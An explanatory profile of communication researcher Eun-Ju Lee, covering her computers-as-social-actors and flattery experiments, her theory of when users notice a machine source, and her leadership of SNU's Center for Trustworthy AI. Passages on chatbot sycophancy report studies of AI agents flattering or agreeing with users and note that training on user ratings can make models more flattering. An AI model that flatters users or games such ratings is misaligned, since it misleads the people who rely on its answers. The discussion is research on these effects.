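# Eun-Ju Lee: Career and Research on How People Respond to Computers and AI

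## Education, university posts and offices in communication research

Eun-Ju Lee is a professor of communication at Seoul National University (SNU) in South Korea who studies how people respond to computers, and to one another through computers. Her work is relevant to AI safety because the harm an AI system does depends partly on how users interpret its answers, and because she directs the university's Center for Trustworthy AI (CTAI). Lee writes in *Director's Greeting* that the center exists to lay the "technical, ethical, and social groundwork" for AI that people can trust.

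Lee has moved between two fields since the 1990s, and she says chance had a lot to do with it. Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use and respond to computers. Research on computer-mediated communication (CMC) examines how people communicate with each other through computers, as in a chat room or in the comments under a news article.

### From Seoul to Stanford

Lee earned a BA and an MA in communication at Seoul National University (SNU), then a PhD in communication with a minor in psychology at Stanford, according to the speakers' page of SDF, a technology and media conference in Seoul (*Into a Shared Future*, 2011). She received the PhD in 2000, according to SNU's page on a research prize she won (*학술연구교육상(연구부문)*).

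Lee went to California to study communication law, but the professor who specialised in it left Stanford a few months before she arrived. She found another adviser, Clifford Nass, who ran a research programme on social responses to communication technology. Lee told this story to Jih-Hsuan Tammy Lin of National Chengchi University in a November 2024 interview, published as Lee and Lin's *Minding the source* (2025). She said that when she joined the doctoral programme she had "absolutely no idea what human-computer interaction was".

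### Computers as social actors

The best-known finding of Nass's programme is that people apply to computers the social rules, such as politeness, that they apply to each other. Both the finding and the research that grew out of it are known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). Reeves and Nass (1996) introduced the idea with an imagined telephone call. If one of them rang a reader to ask how well the reader liked their book, the reader would probably be polite and say it was fine. The reader might give someone else a less positive answer.

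Nass and colleagues turned this into an experiment. A computer that spoke tutored each participant, who then took a test. The computer then evaluated the participant's performance and praised its own. Afterwards, the participant answered 21 questions about how well the computer had done, rating adjectives on a ten-point scale from "describes very poorly" to "describes very well". A third of the participants answered on the computer they had just used, a third on another computer across the room, and a third with pencil and paper. All three groups answered the same questions in the same order.

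Those who answered on the computer they were judging gave it significantly better ratings than either of the other groups. The computer across the room was the important control, because ratings entered there should also have risen if people rated all computers leniently or were more generous on a screen than on paper. The researchers had also chosen expert computer users, who were unlikely to think that a computer deserved politeness, and the participants denied having been polite. A follow-up with a text-based computer produced the same pattern, so the effect did not depend on a voice.

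People applied other social rules to computers too. American users gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer. Japanese users also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. Nass distinguished this behaviour from pleading with a car that will not start. A driver who does that knows what he is doing and soon stops, whereas the participants had as much time as they wanted and still did not believe they were behaving socially.

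The usual explanation is mindlessness, which means responding to familiar cues out of habit without considering other relevant facts, such as that the source is a machine. When a computer uses language and acts as a teacher, people respond to it as they habitually respond to teachers. The politeness experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since people might also deny being polite to a computer because admitting it sounds foolish. Lee addressed this problem in her own experiments on flattery between 2008 and 2010.

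### The Stanford papers and the dissertation

The online computer science bibliography dblp lists three papers from Lee's Stanford years under her entry, *Eun-Ju Lee 0001*. They concern the kind of cue, such as a face or a voice, that Nass believed caused social responses.

Nass, Eun-Young Kim and Lee presented *When My Face Is the Interface* in a session on faces at the 1998 CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction (ACM, *Clifford Nass Sessions*, 1998). Their experiment compared interacting with one's own face on a computer to interacting with someone else's. One's own face is an unusual case for CASA because it is very familiar but does not belong to another person.

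In 1999 Lee and Nass moved from studying a single partner to studying several agents, the characters through which a program addresses the user. They tested how conformity, the tendency to adjust one's answers to match those of others, depends on the number of agents and how the computer represents them. Several people who agree usually carry more weight than one, partly because each may have reached the answer independently. But one program may produce all the agents on a computer, so their agreement may not be evidence of anything, and a user who conforms because there are several of them is treating them as separate people.

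In *Persuasive computing*, Xu and Lombard later varied whether users shared a colour with a group of computer agents. Users who shared the agents' colour came to identify with them as a group, which in turn affected conformity, attraction to the group and how trustworthy the group seemed. A group of agents can therefore influence a user through shared identity as well as through its size.

The third paper, which Lee wrote with Nass and Scott Brave in 2000, asks in its title whether computer-generated speech can have gender, and tests whether gender stereotypes apply to it. Like the 1999 paper it is a two-page conference abstract. Lee came back to the subject at full length in 2003, in a journal article on whether the "gender" of a computer changes its informational social influence, that is, how far people accept its answers as evidence of what is correct, and on whether the type of task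 makes a difference. (Not every paper by "Lee and Nass" is hers. Kwan Min Lee also published with Nass, and several other researchers share the name Eun-Ju Lee.)

HCI fascinated her, but she also wanted to look more deeply into how people communicate, not only to apply existing theories to a new setting. So she compared HCI with CMC in her dissertation. The comparison bears on a weakness in the politeness experiment, which had no human partner. All three groups rated a computer, and the conclusion that they treated it as they would treat a person depends on earlier research on people. A study can test that conclusion directly by comparing a computer partner with a human partner whom the user also meets only on a screen.

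### Davis, and the return to Seoul

Lee joined the University of California, Davis, as an assistant professor in 2001. Lee and Lin write that she was told explicitly there to publish in communication journals, not conference proceedings. All three of her Stanford papers had come out through a conference. After 2000, the next conference paper dblp lists for her is from 2023, on safer answers from language models, and she was one of its thirteen co-authors.

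The instruction pushed her towards CMC, though she kept up some HCI research. At first she asked much the same questions about people as she had about machines. She followed the 2003 article on the computer's gender with one in 2004 on gendered characters that represent people in CMC, and one in 2005 on how a communicator's sex and self-confidence affect that person's influence. She also researched the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE). According to this model, people who cannot see one another as individuals, for instance in an anonymous chat, may come to think of themselves mainly as members of a group and follow its norms more closely. In a 2006 article, she examined when and how this increases conformity. The 1999 abstract had also dealt with conformity, but with computer agents in place of people. A 2007 article on group polarization, the drift of a group towards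 more extreme opinions, is among the four that Seoul National University counts as her representative papers.

Besides Nass, Lee names one other mentor, Professor Berger, who would stop by her office on his way home and talk for an hour about research topics, statistics and reviewers' nasty comments. She published three articles with Charles Berger between 2003 and 2007, two of them on how people react to rising or threatening trends.

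Davis gave her tenure and promoted her to associate professor in 2007. She left for SNU in 2008, but SNU gave her no laboratory space, so she moved to online experiments and looked for behaviour she could study that way. She noticed readers' comments on news sites as soon as she was back, because they were much less common in the United States at the time. People had always talked about the news with friends and family, but now they could read strangers' opinions directly beneath a story, and Lee wanted to know how that affected their understanding of it. A 2010 article with Yoon Jae Jang examined how others' reactions on news portals affect readers' perception of reality, and a 2012 article examined how comments affect the bias that readers see in the news.

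Her second new subject was politicians' use of social media. While other communication researchers were studying how ordinary users form impressions and keep up relationships on the new platforms, Lee asked what happens when a politician uses them to address the public, and whether this fosters a parasocial relationship, a one-sided sense of knowing a public figure. She then studied misinformation. In 2020 she brought these three subjects together in a theoretical model of authenticity in CMC. Existing theories started from communication between individuals, and she could find no equivalent for messages that reach a mass audience, such as user comments or a celebrity's posts.

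Lee told Lin that her research had "evolved as a series of responses to the demands of my situation". Her publication record largely fits this account. Among the journal articles in the dblp list, none between 2010 and 2022 is about how people respond to a machine as a communicator. The list is incomplete, since it lacks the 2007 article on polarization, but missing entries are unlikely to explain a twelve-year gap in one of her two main fields. Through each move she remained interested in mechanism, in why a cue or a group changes what people believe, and she says this made it possible to change settings. She also kept teaching HCI. Her courses, according to Seoul National University's *LEE Eun-Ju*, include HCI and Communication for undergraduates and Studies in Computer-Mediated Communication for graduate students.

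### Editor and association president

Lee became editor-in-chief of *Human Communication Research* (HCR), one of the field's leading journals, and co-editor of *Media Psychology*. She says she had never thought of editing HCR, and she attributes the post to the fact that she "was never late with journal reviews". She knew how pressed for time junior researchers are, so she put reviews first and tried to make her comments thoughtful. Editors invited her onto their boards, then made her an associate editor, and eventually editor-in-chief. By 2011 she sat on the boards of HCR, *Communication Research*, the *Journal of Communication* and *Media Psychology*. SDF counted nine top-paper awards from scholarly associations by the same year, and these may also have helped.

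Lee advises younger researchers against studies that test one combination after another from a "laundry list of variables" with little theory behind them. She told Lin that such work adds publications but not necessarily understanding. Her example is research on news written by AI. A study could simply compare how readers rate it with how they rate news written by people. Lee would rather test whether hostile media perception, the tendency of partisans to see coverage as biased against their own side, changes when readers believe a machine wrote the article. The result would add to knowledge of an older theory and would stay relevant when the software changes.

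Her first office in the International Communication Association (ICA) was a seat on its board as member-at-large for East Asia. SDF described her in 2011 as the first Korean communication scholar elected to such a seat. She was president of the association in 2023–24. She doubts that she would have won the election had she stayed at Davis, because ICA was trying to broaden its leadership and nominated her to represent Asian communication scholars. She felt flattered, frightened and unprepared, but she accepted the nomination because she wanted students and younger scholars to see her example and think that they might be able to do the same.

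One theme of Lee's presidency was ICA's reach beyond the United States. In *ICA President's December Column*, Lee (2023) reported on a regional conference held that October in Cape Town and Stellenbosch, which had been planned for 2020 but was delayed several times by the pandemic. More than 150 people from 19 countries attended. By then, ICA had also set up regional chapters in Nigeria and Kenya. In the same column, she announced an issue of HCR for the journal's fiftieth anniversary, which included her article on when people notice that a source is a machine. While president, she also directed CTAI, which she has led since 2022, and for part of her term she was vice dean of academic affairs in SNU's College of Social Sciences.

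### Honours

The sources for the honours in the table are Seoul National University and Lee and Lin, and the source for the latest one is *Media*, CTAI's list of press coverage.

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2003, 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 | ICA Top Paper Award |
| 2006, 2007, 2008 | Top Paper Award of the National Communication Association (United States) |
| 2011, 2017, 2018 | Best-paper awards at the conferences of the Korean Society for Journalism and Communication Studies |
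| 2019 | ICA Fellow |
| 2022 | Gallup Korea prize for academic papers |
| By December 2023 | SNU award for research |
| 2025 | ICA Outstanding Article Award |
| Reported June 2026 | Presidential commendation for contributions to information culture |

The date of the SNU award is inferred from a special lecture that Lee gave to mark it on 1 December 2023, which CTAI lists among its events. In the interview with Lin, the 2025 award for the HCR anniversary article is called the "Best Journal Article Award" in the introduction and the "Outstanding Article Award" in a footnote. The footnote is very probably right, because ICA gave an award of that name in 2022, according to Klein College of Media and Communication's *Professor Lance Holbert, Esul Park, KLN '21, win ICA Outstanding Article Award* (2022).

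## Experiments on flattery, and a theory of when people notice the machine

Between 2008 and 2010 Lee ran a series of experiments on computers that flatter their users. She wanted to know why people respond socially to machines. Flattery is useful for studying this because it can affect how much a user likes the computer separately from whether the user takes its advice. The experiments are also relevant to a current problem in AI safety, chatbots' tendency to praise users and agree with them. In 2024 Lee published a theory of when people pay attention to the fact that they are dealing with a machine.

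Lee set out to test a result from her own adviser's research programme. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave each person generic feedback, sincere praise, or flattery, meaning insincere praise. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. Even so, compared with people who got generic feedback, they felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much like those who received sincere praise. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

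Like the politeness experiment, this one had no human partner for comparison. The effects it found were also all on feelings and opinions, so they don't show whether flattery makes people more likely to follow advice.

### Liking the computer and taking its advice

In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), Lee had participants play a trivia game with a computer they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, while others also received praise for their performance. The computer communicated through either text with a cartoon character or synthetic speech, and the character or voice was either male or female. Lee also compared the responses of men and women.

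Flattery improved people's overall impression of the computer and their rating of its performance, as it had in 1997, but only in the version with text and a character, and only among women. It also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. Participants followed suggestions from male cartoon characters more than from female ones, but Lee found no such gender difference with synthetic speech.

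Lee suggested that synthetic speech might suppress social responses by reminding listeners that they are dealing with a machine. But only the text version came with a character, and the character may have caused the social responses.

*I like you, but I won't listen to you*, a 2009 article listed in the online bibliography *Eun-Ju Lee*, has the same split in its title. It examined whether the effect of flattery on users' feelings and behaviour depends on their rationality, in the psychological sense of a general tendency to think analytically.

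Lee then used flattery to compare two explanations of CASA. One is anthropomorphism, the idea that people respond socially because the machine seems human to them. If that is right, a more humanlike interface should strengthen the effects of flattery. The other explanation is mindlessness, meaning that people respond out of habit. In that case, the effects should be stronger in people who are thinking less, whether by temperament or because they are busy.

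Lee reported two experiments in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010). In the first, people rated the computer more positively when it had a humanlike cartoon character. The character also lowered the self-confidence of less analytical participants, which Lee interpreted as a sign of social facilitation, the effect that the presence of others has on a person's performance. Flattery made these participants less likely to accept the computer's suggestions but had no such effect on the more analytical ones.

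In the second experiment, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments. They also became more suspicious of its claims and rejected its answers more often. When Lee gave participants another task at the same time, the suspicion and the rejection both disappeared.

The second experiment partly supports the mindlessness explanation. Doubting a flatterer seems to take mental effort, which distracted people may be unable to make. By that reasoning, analytical people should have been more suspicious in the first experiment, but it was the less analytical people who resisted the flattery. Being less analytical by habit may differ from being briefly distracted. Suspicion also does not prove that participants were thinking about the machine, because people can be wary of human flatterers too, and Lee did not compare the computer with one.

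*The more humanlike, the better?*, also from 2010, tested the effect of a computer's voice. In another trivia game, the computer used either recorded human speech or synthetic speech, and either flattered the player or gave generic feedback. The human voice did not make flattery more effective, which counts against anthropomorphism as the explanation. It did lead people who were less analytical or relied more on intuition, but not others, to like the computer more and follow its suggestions more often, whereas flattery can make users less likely to follow them.

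The result with the secondary task probably matters most for present-day AI. Many people consult a chatbot while doing something else, so they are in roughly the same position as Lee's distracted participants.

### An AI moderator and an unwelcome decision

Lee returned to studying machines in 2022 with *Something's Fishy About It*, an online experiment on how readers' comments are moderated. Its 384 participants visited a news website where either an AI or a human moderator had removed some of the comments. The remaining comments either agreed or disagreed with the participant's opinion. Participants saw a real explanation for the removals, a placebic one, which has the form of a reason but contains no information, or no explanation.

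Participants suspected the AI of political motives more than they suspected the human either when the remaining comments went against their own views or when the site did not explain the removals. A real explanation reduced suspicion compared with no explanation, but only for the AI. Explaining decisions may therefore help a website more after it replaces human moderators with software.

The experiment also measured how strongly participants believed that AI is "objective, neutral, accurate, and fair". This belief is a favourable version of the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging a message by general beliefs about machines. When an AI moderated without explanation, participants held this belief more strongly if the remaining comments agreed with them. When a human moderated, they held it more strongly if the remaining comments disagreed with them, apparently because AI then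 looked like a good replacement for a person who had done the job badly.

Researchers often use the machine heuristic to explain people's reactions to machines. Here the belief itself shifted depending on whether participants liked the outcome, so what looks like a general view of machines may partly be a reaction to the latest decision.

### Minding the source

Lee's 2024 article in *Human Communication Research*, which won the ICA award, starts from a conflict between CASA and the machine heuristic. In the interview with Lee and Lin, she called CASA "a sort of Bible-like principle" in the field. According to CASA, users mindlessly treat computers as they treat people. But researchers use the machine heuristic to explain why people judge a machine's output differently from a person's.

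The two ideas may make opposite predictions about the same occasions, because mental shortcuts generally have the most influence when people are making little effort to think. If the machine heuristic works like other shortcuts, mindless users should rely on it heavily and show the largest difference between their responses to machines and to people. CASA implies that mindless users should respond to both in the same way.

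Lee's solution was to make the machine heuristic conditional on attention to the source. By default, people respond to the social cues in a message without thinking about who or what produced it. As long as the exchange goes as they expect, they have no reason to consider the source, and they treat the machine much as they would treat a person. When something doesn't match their expectations, they may start to attend to the source. Their beliefs about machines affect their response only if they do.

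These beliefs can be favorable or unfavorable to the machine. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale measuring how strongly individuals rely on the shortcut. They identified six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Someone who notices the machine and considers it fair will probably accept a decision that someone who considers it rigid would reject.

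Lee described the 2024 theory to Lin as a "spin-off" of her 2020 model of authenticity, specialised for communication with machines. *Authenticity Model of (Mass-Oriented) Computer-Mediated Communication* brings together research on how authentic people judge the source, the message and the interaction to be. A voter who reads a politician's post, for example, may wonder whether the politician wrote it, whether it is sincere, and whether a reply would reach anyone.

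The moderation experiment is an example. Suppose a reader who supports a tax rise opens the comments under a story about it, on a site that names an AI as its moderator. If most of the remaining comments also support the tax, the reader isn't surprised, gives no thought to the moderator, and reacts much as if it were human. If all of them oppose the tax, the reader wonders what happened to the others, and it now matters that the moderator is an AI. A reader who thinks of AI as neutral may decide that the deleted comments broke the rules, while one who thinks an AI does whatever its owner wants may suspect censorship. A good explanation from the site could resolve the question before either reader falls back on such beliefs.

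Some of the 2022 results fit this theory. Participants were more suspicious of the AI than of the human when the comments opposed their views, which is when one would expect them to start thinking about the source. The results on belief in AI's fairness fit less well. Under an unexplained AI moderator, that belief was stronger when participants had seen comments they agreed with and presumably had less reason to be surprised. The theory can also explain the effect of the secondary task in 2010, if distracted people failed to notice that a computer's compliments were odd. But Lee told Lin that she had developed the model in light of earlier findings, so its agreement with her own findings is not an independent test.

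### Testing the theory

In November 2024 Lee said that the model still needed empirical testing, and that after publishing it she had become anxious about how other researchers would respond. Anyone who proposes a falsifiable theory, she said, "should have the courage to be proven wrong". She would like the evidence to support the model, but if it does not, she will have to explain which part fails and why.

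A direct test would give people the same message from either a human or a machine, and would either meet or upset their expectations. If the theory is right, people should respond differently to the human and the machine mainly when their expectations are upset, and attention to the source should account for the difference. Researchers would need to measure expectations and attention separately from the response. Otherwise they could explain any difference afterwards by saying that something must have surprised the participants.

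Later research covers parts of this. Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *I am not your typical chatbot*, had 204 people talk with an AI chatbot that improvised. People who expected little and got little were more satisfied than people whose expectations the chatbot violated. Expectations clearly affect how people evaluate a chatbot, but because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether a failed expectation widens the gap between how people respond to a human and to a machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* bears on the direction of the machine heuristic's effect. The researchers had reasons to think that an AI label might make corrections more persuasive, including the machine heuristic. According to the paper's full title, the chatbots worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

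Other researchers agree that the field needs to connect these ideas, but they don't always agree on how. Lew and Walther (2023) set out two rival explanations of how people respond to AI. In the first, people follow familiar communication scripts, so what the AI says matters most. In the second, people react to violated expectations, so the source matters most. Lee's theory allows for both, because it holds that people turn from the message to its source when an expectation fails. *Exploring the integrative heuristic processing*, a study of relationships between people and AI, calls for a framework that includes CASA, machine heuristics and expectancy violation, the ideas that Lee combines.

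Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, had already proposed a different extension of CASA. They argue that anthropomorphism can be mindless or mindful, and that the two are complementary. This means someone can be fully aware of the machine and still treat it socially, whereas in Lee's theory awareness leads people to apply their beliefs about machines. Lombard and Xu also give more weight to the kind of cue, classing a face or a human-sounding voice as a primary cue, sufficient to evoke a social response, and a machine-sounding voice as a weaker, secondary one. Lee's 2008 finding on synthetic speech is consistent with this, but her 2010 finding that a human voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery is harder to reconcile with it.

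In *Rethinking the mindfulness and mindlessness in media evocation of human–machine communication*, Wang, Luo and Liu (2026) studied an in-car robot called Nomi. They concluded that different conditions trigger mindfulness and mindlessness, and that discussions of what a machine is should consider the particular relationship and context. A failed expectation may therefore be only one of several things that make people notice a machine.

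### Does CASA still hold for computers?

A more basic challenge is to the default in Lee's theory, that people treat a machine like a person when they are not thinking about the source. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text version of Nass and colleagues' 1994 politeness experiment. Of Heyselaar's 132 participants, 74 rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar left out the original pencil-and-paper group.

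The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. In the original, which had ten people per group, the average was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Heyselaar chose a sample size that gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in 1994, though it could have missed a small one.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly typed documents and email, and a computer that behaved at all socially was new to them. On this view, CASA applies to emerging technologies, and the social responses wear off as people get used to the technology. In support, Heyselaar cites earlier studies, including a 2005 study that found social responses to a talking navigation system and a 2003 study that found none to a text chatbot. But chatbots may not have been familiar to people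 in 2003, and the argument is weak if researchers decide what was novel only after seeing the results.

Heyselaar also mentions the simpler possibility that people today assume all computers share data, in which case those who moved to the next room may have been polite there too. The averages are compatible with this, since both are close to the rating the polite group gave in 1994. However, comparing Stanford undergraduates then with participants at a Dutch university three decades later cannot settle the question.

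Another reply follows from Lee's theory. People who grew up with computers may expect a teaching program to be a plain tool, so one that praises itself could seem odd and draw their attention to the machine, leaving them no reason to be polite to it. But such a program should have seemed at least as odd in 1994, when people were polite to it. Lee's theory also leads to a different prediction about new technology than Heyselaar's explanation does. If novelty produces social responses, as Heyselaar proposes, a surprising machine should get more of them, whereas if surprise makes people think about the source, as in Lee's theory, it should often get fewer. An experiment that varied people's familiarity with a system and measured whether they thought about the source could help decide between the two.

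Researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the replication. *One size fits all?* cites it to support the finding that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the result for desktop computers but expects CASA to apply to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and respond to prompts with text. Its reasons are that LLMs are still emerging and give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could.

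### Flattery from AI agents

Experiments with AI agents suggest that the split between warmth and trust in Lee's findings on flattery still holds, even if people have stopped being polite to computers. Sun, Liao and Yang (2026), in *When Flattery Backfires*, had 167 people get product recommendations from a brand's AI agent, and a more flattering agent seemed warmer but less authentic. The closest parallel to Lee's trivia games, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, is a study of humanlikeness rather than flattery. Sidney Scott-Sharoni asked people trivia questions, showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. Participants rated humanlike agents better, but the more humanlike they found an agent, the less they changed their answers.

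In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated praising users from adopting their opinions, two behaviours that people usually group together as sycophancy. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent was either complimentary or neutral in tone. After asking for the participant's opinion, it either argued for that opinion or continued to present both sides.

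Complimentary agents gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody, which was associated with higher trust. This resembles the increase in liking that Lee found. But complimentary agents seemed less authentic when they took the user's side than when they stayed balanced, averaging 3.55 and 4.03 on a seven-point scale. Agents with a neutral tone seemed more authentic when they took the user's side, averaging 4.09 against 3.71 when they stayed balanced. Trust followed the same pattern, mediated by perceived authenticity.

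The effect was small, and participants rated the complimentary agent as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), so the result needs to be replicated. Sun and Wang measured trust with a questionnaire, whereas Lee recorded whether people accepted the computer's answers.

Sun and Wang's explanation is close to Lee's theory. People take a single friendly cue at face value, but several at once can make them suspect a motive and examine the agent more closely. Flattery may therefore be the easier kind of sycophancy for users to resist, because it can make them suspicious. An agent that calmly agrees with everything they believe gives them much less reason to wonder what they are talking to.

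## Leading a centre for trustworthy AI and speaking about AI in public

In 2022, the year she published her experiment on AI moderators, Lee became director of the new Center for Trustworthy AI. Its first principal investigator was Haksoo Ko, a professor in SNU's School of Law. In *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*, Ko writes that he left to chair the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, shortly after the main research projects had begun. He took no part in the center's research during his three-year appointment and returned to the university in October 2025, so he probably left around October 2022.

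Ko does not mention Lee in his message, and Lee does not explain in her greeting as director how she got the job. Ko calls himself the initial principal investigator, not a former director, so Lee may not have taken over the same post. Her more than twenty years of research on why people believe or doubt what they see on a screen was an obvious qualification, but whether she was chosen for it is a guess.

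### What the center does

CTAI is a Convergence Research Center, a type of South Korean research center that combines several disciplines, and the National Research Foundation of Korea funds its research. Its members come from engineering, statistics, communication, law, economics and philosophy. A question about AI can easily involve most of these fields. For example, an engineer can measure how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified men and women, a legal scholar can assess whether the gap counts as unlawful discrimination, and a communication researcher like Lee can study whether applicants will accept the program's decisions.

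Lee sets out four aims for the centre. The first is to define trustworthy AI, establish criteria for evaluating it, and write technical documents with standard verification procedures. The second is to test whether AI models meet the criteria and develop technology to adapt them "within feasible limits". The third is to build solutions that use this technology, and the fourth is to train people who can work across disciplines. Some models may have faults that can't feasibly be fixed, and Lee does not say what should happen to them.

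Her definition of trustworthy AI covers fairness, safety, explainability, transparency, robustness, security and privacy. Explainability means people can find out why a system produced a result, and robustness means the system keeps working when someone gives it unusual or deliberately misleading input. These are all properties of the system, but users may still distrust a system that has them or trust one that doesn't.

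Lee's argument for such a centre, however, relies partly on how people feel about AI. She warns that harms such as bias and discrimination could increase mistrust, which could hold back the technology and the industry. Companies and funders can accept this reason, but these harms also matter apart from their effect on trust. Someone refused a loan by a biased program is worse off even if she never suspects the program and still trusts AI as much as before.

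One of CTAI's three research groups studies fairness and safety, another transparency and explainability, and the third robustness, security and privacy. The third group produced all eight papers that CTAI featured on its Korean home page in 2025. One was about guard models, which screen for harmful content, and another was about red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another was about federated learning, which trains a model on data from many places without gathering the data in one place.

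A 2024 version of CTAI's home page featured eight other papers, on subjects including the factual consistency of automatic summaries and the prediction of early Alzheimer's disease. Judging by their titles, none of the sixteen papers was about how people perceive AI. A home page shows only a selection, but this one gives little idea of the part Lee's field is supposed to play in the center's work.

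### Turning perceptions into measurements

According to CTAI's *Who We Are*, the center wants to go beyond abstract ethical principles and set practical standards for the harms that particular uses of AI cause. Its researchers study the benefits and risks of AI systems, and people's perceptions of and attitudes towards them. They hope to turn the findings into standards, and the standards into "quantifiable metrics" that developers can build into products. CTAI's *Our Research* adds that the resulting framework for assessing AI should fit South Korea's society and legal system.

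CTAI gives no worked example in either text, but Lee's experiments on flattery suggest a possible one. In 2010, her participants liked a flattering computer more but believed it less. The easiest way for a company to test whether its chatbot deserves trust is to ask users how much they like it. If the company looked only at those ratings, it would conclude that flattery had improved the chatbot, even if users believed it less.

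A better test would also measure how often users believe the chatbot when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. A standard could set a limit for each rate. It could also require a second round with users who are busy with something else, since distraction removed the suspicion in Lee's experiment.

Researchers say that trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is. CTAI's *Conferences* lists an April 2025 session on this, "Calibrating Trust in Conversational Generative AI". A year later the center held a seminar on technical problems in trustworthy AI. CTAI gives a news headline about the seminar that links hallucinations, sycophancy and rule-breaking to reward functions, the scores that a model learns to maximize in training. If the score depends on users' ratings and users like to hear praise, training can make a model more flattering. Lee's findings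 on liking and acceptance suggest that engineers should be careful about which of the two they reward.

Perceptions are also hard to use as a measure because people's belief in the fairness of AI can shift with the latest outcome, as it did in Lee's 2022 experiment. A company that surveys users just after its AI has made a decision will therefore partly measure whether they liked the decision.

A fall in suspicion also does not show that an AI deserves trust. A biased moderator that explains its decisions convincingly might reduce suspicion as much as a fair one. Someone has to test the moderator's fairness directly, for instance by checking whether it removes equally rude comments from both sides at the same rate. Studying perceptions can show where a product misleads people or drives them away, but the center still needs its engineers and statisticians to determine whether the product works.

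### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Its aim, according to a headline from the broadcaster SBS, is to prevent misuse of AI and loss of control over it. CTAI lists an article about the institute from the technology news site ZDNET under the English title "CTAI Collaborates with Newly Launched AISI", but the article's Korean headline is about what the institute does, who works there and on what terms. CTAI's title is some evidence of cooperation, but it does not show what the two organizations have done together. There is firmer evidence of a partnership with the Barun ICT research institute at Yonsei University, also in Seoul, with which CTAI signed an agreement in April 2025.

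Lee has had some involvement in planning for AI safety. Her name appears in CTAI's list of events beside two from 2026, a roundtable that consulted stakeholders on an "AI Safety Ecosystem Master Plan" and a symposium on data privacy.

### Lee's columns for communication researchers

Lee wrote about AI for other researchers while she was president of the ICA. Her last column, *President's June Column* (Lee, 2024), drew on a speech she had given to the Korean Society for Journalism and Communication Studies. The society had asked her what the future of communication research would look like, and she ended up talking about what she thought researchers should study.

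AI comes up twice in her advice. She wants researchers to engage with social problems, and she says they can offer policymakers recommendations for "human-centered AI systems". She also lists persuading people to wear masks and get vaccinated, teaching them not to fall for misinformation, and alerting them to the effects of hate speech. AI is thus one of several public problems on which communication researchers can contribute evidence.

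She also asks her colleagues to "humanize communication research". She argues that understanding how people relate to one another is becoming more important because of the "proliferation of non-human agents in every facet of social processes". She mentions the "so-called loneliness epidemic" and says that communication researchers know the social and emotional side of communication better than people in neighboring disciplines do.

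Lee reached this conclusion even though she had just published a theory about machines. She does not spell out her reasoning, but research on machines often needs a human comparison. For instance, it is hard to say whether a chatbot makes a good companion without knowing what people get from human company. Lee does not say in the column whether she thinks chatbots relieve loneliness or make it worse.

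Two more of her recommendations apply to research on AI, although she does not make the connection. She says that researchers, like the audiences they study, have a negativity bias and tend to document harm. She would like more work that "informs us what to do, not just what not to do". A study showing that users believe a chatbot's mistakes would do this only if it also found a way to make them check. She also praises attempts to combine theories that once seemed irreconcilable. Her example is from research on marginalized groups and the media, but she had recently tried something similar with CASA and the machine heuristic.

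*President Eun-Ju Lee November Column* (Lee, 2023) deals with trust and false information, which Lee has since written about for the general public, though the column does not discuss AI. That October, she moderated a conversation at SNU with A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the *New York Times*. She asked how anyone can defend press freedom when many people do not trust the established press, and how newspapers can fight misinformation when people blame partisan outlets for it. She also asked whether the *Times*'s use of reader data risks giving readers what they want over what they need. Lee wrote that she did not necessarily share the skepticism behind these questions.

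Lee was struck by how much journalists and researchers have in common. Both seek the truth, and she thinks both need humility to do it. Researchers, in her view, should try to falsify their own predictions and "accept what the data reveal even when they prove us wrong".

### Speaking to the public

Since 2025 Lee has also addressed a general audience in South Korea, on the public broadcaster KBS and in columns for the newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*. The table shows the appearances and columns that CTAI lists under her name, with the dates it gives.

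| Date | Where | Title or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2025 | KBS, *Issue Pick* | "The Swamp of Illusion: Why Is Reliance on Algorithms Dangerous?" |
| 30 October 2025 | *Dong-A Ilbo* | Opinion column |
| 4 November 2025 | GISC 2025 | Special lecture |
| 27 November 2025 | *Dong-A Ilbo* | "Not a matter of difference, but of falsehood" |
| 26 June 2026 | *Dong-A Ilbo* | "Why Do People Spread Misinformation?" |
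| 23 July 2026 | Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law | Seminar on "AI and Legal Tech" |
| 22 September 2026 | *Dong-A Ilbo* | "People talking to stones" |

In her greeting, Lee names bias, discrimination and the mistrust they can cause as risks of AI. The title of the KBS lecture adds reliance on algorithms. She often discusses misinformation, but she does not attribute it to AI in her 2023 and 2024 ICA columns. In the greeting and those two columns, she does not say whether AI could cause a catastrophe or how strictly governments should regulate it.

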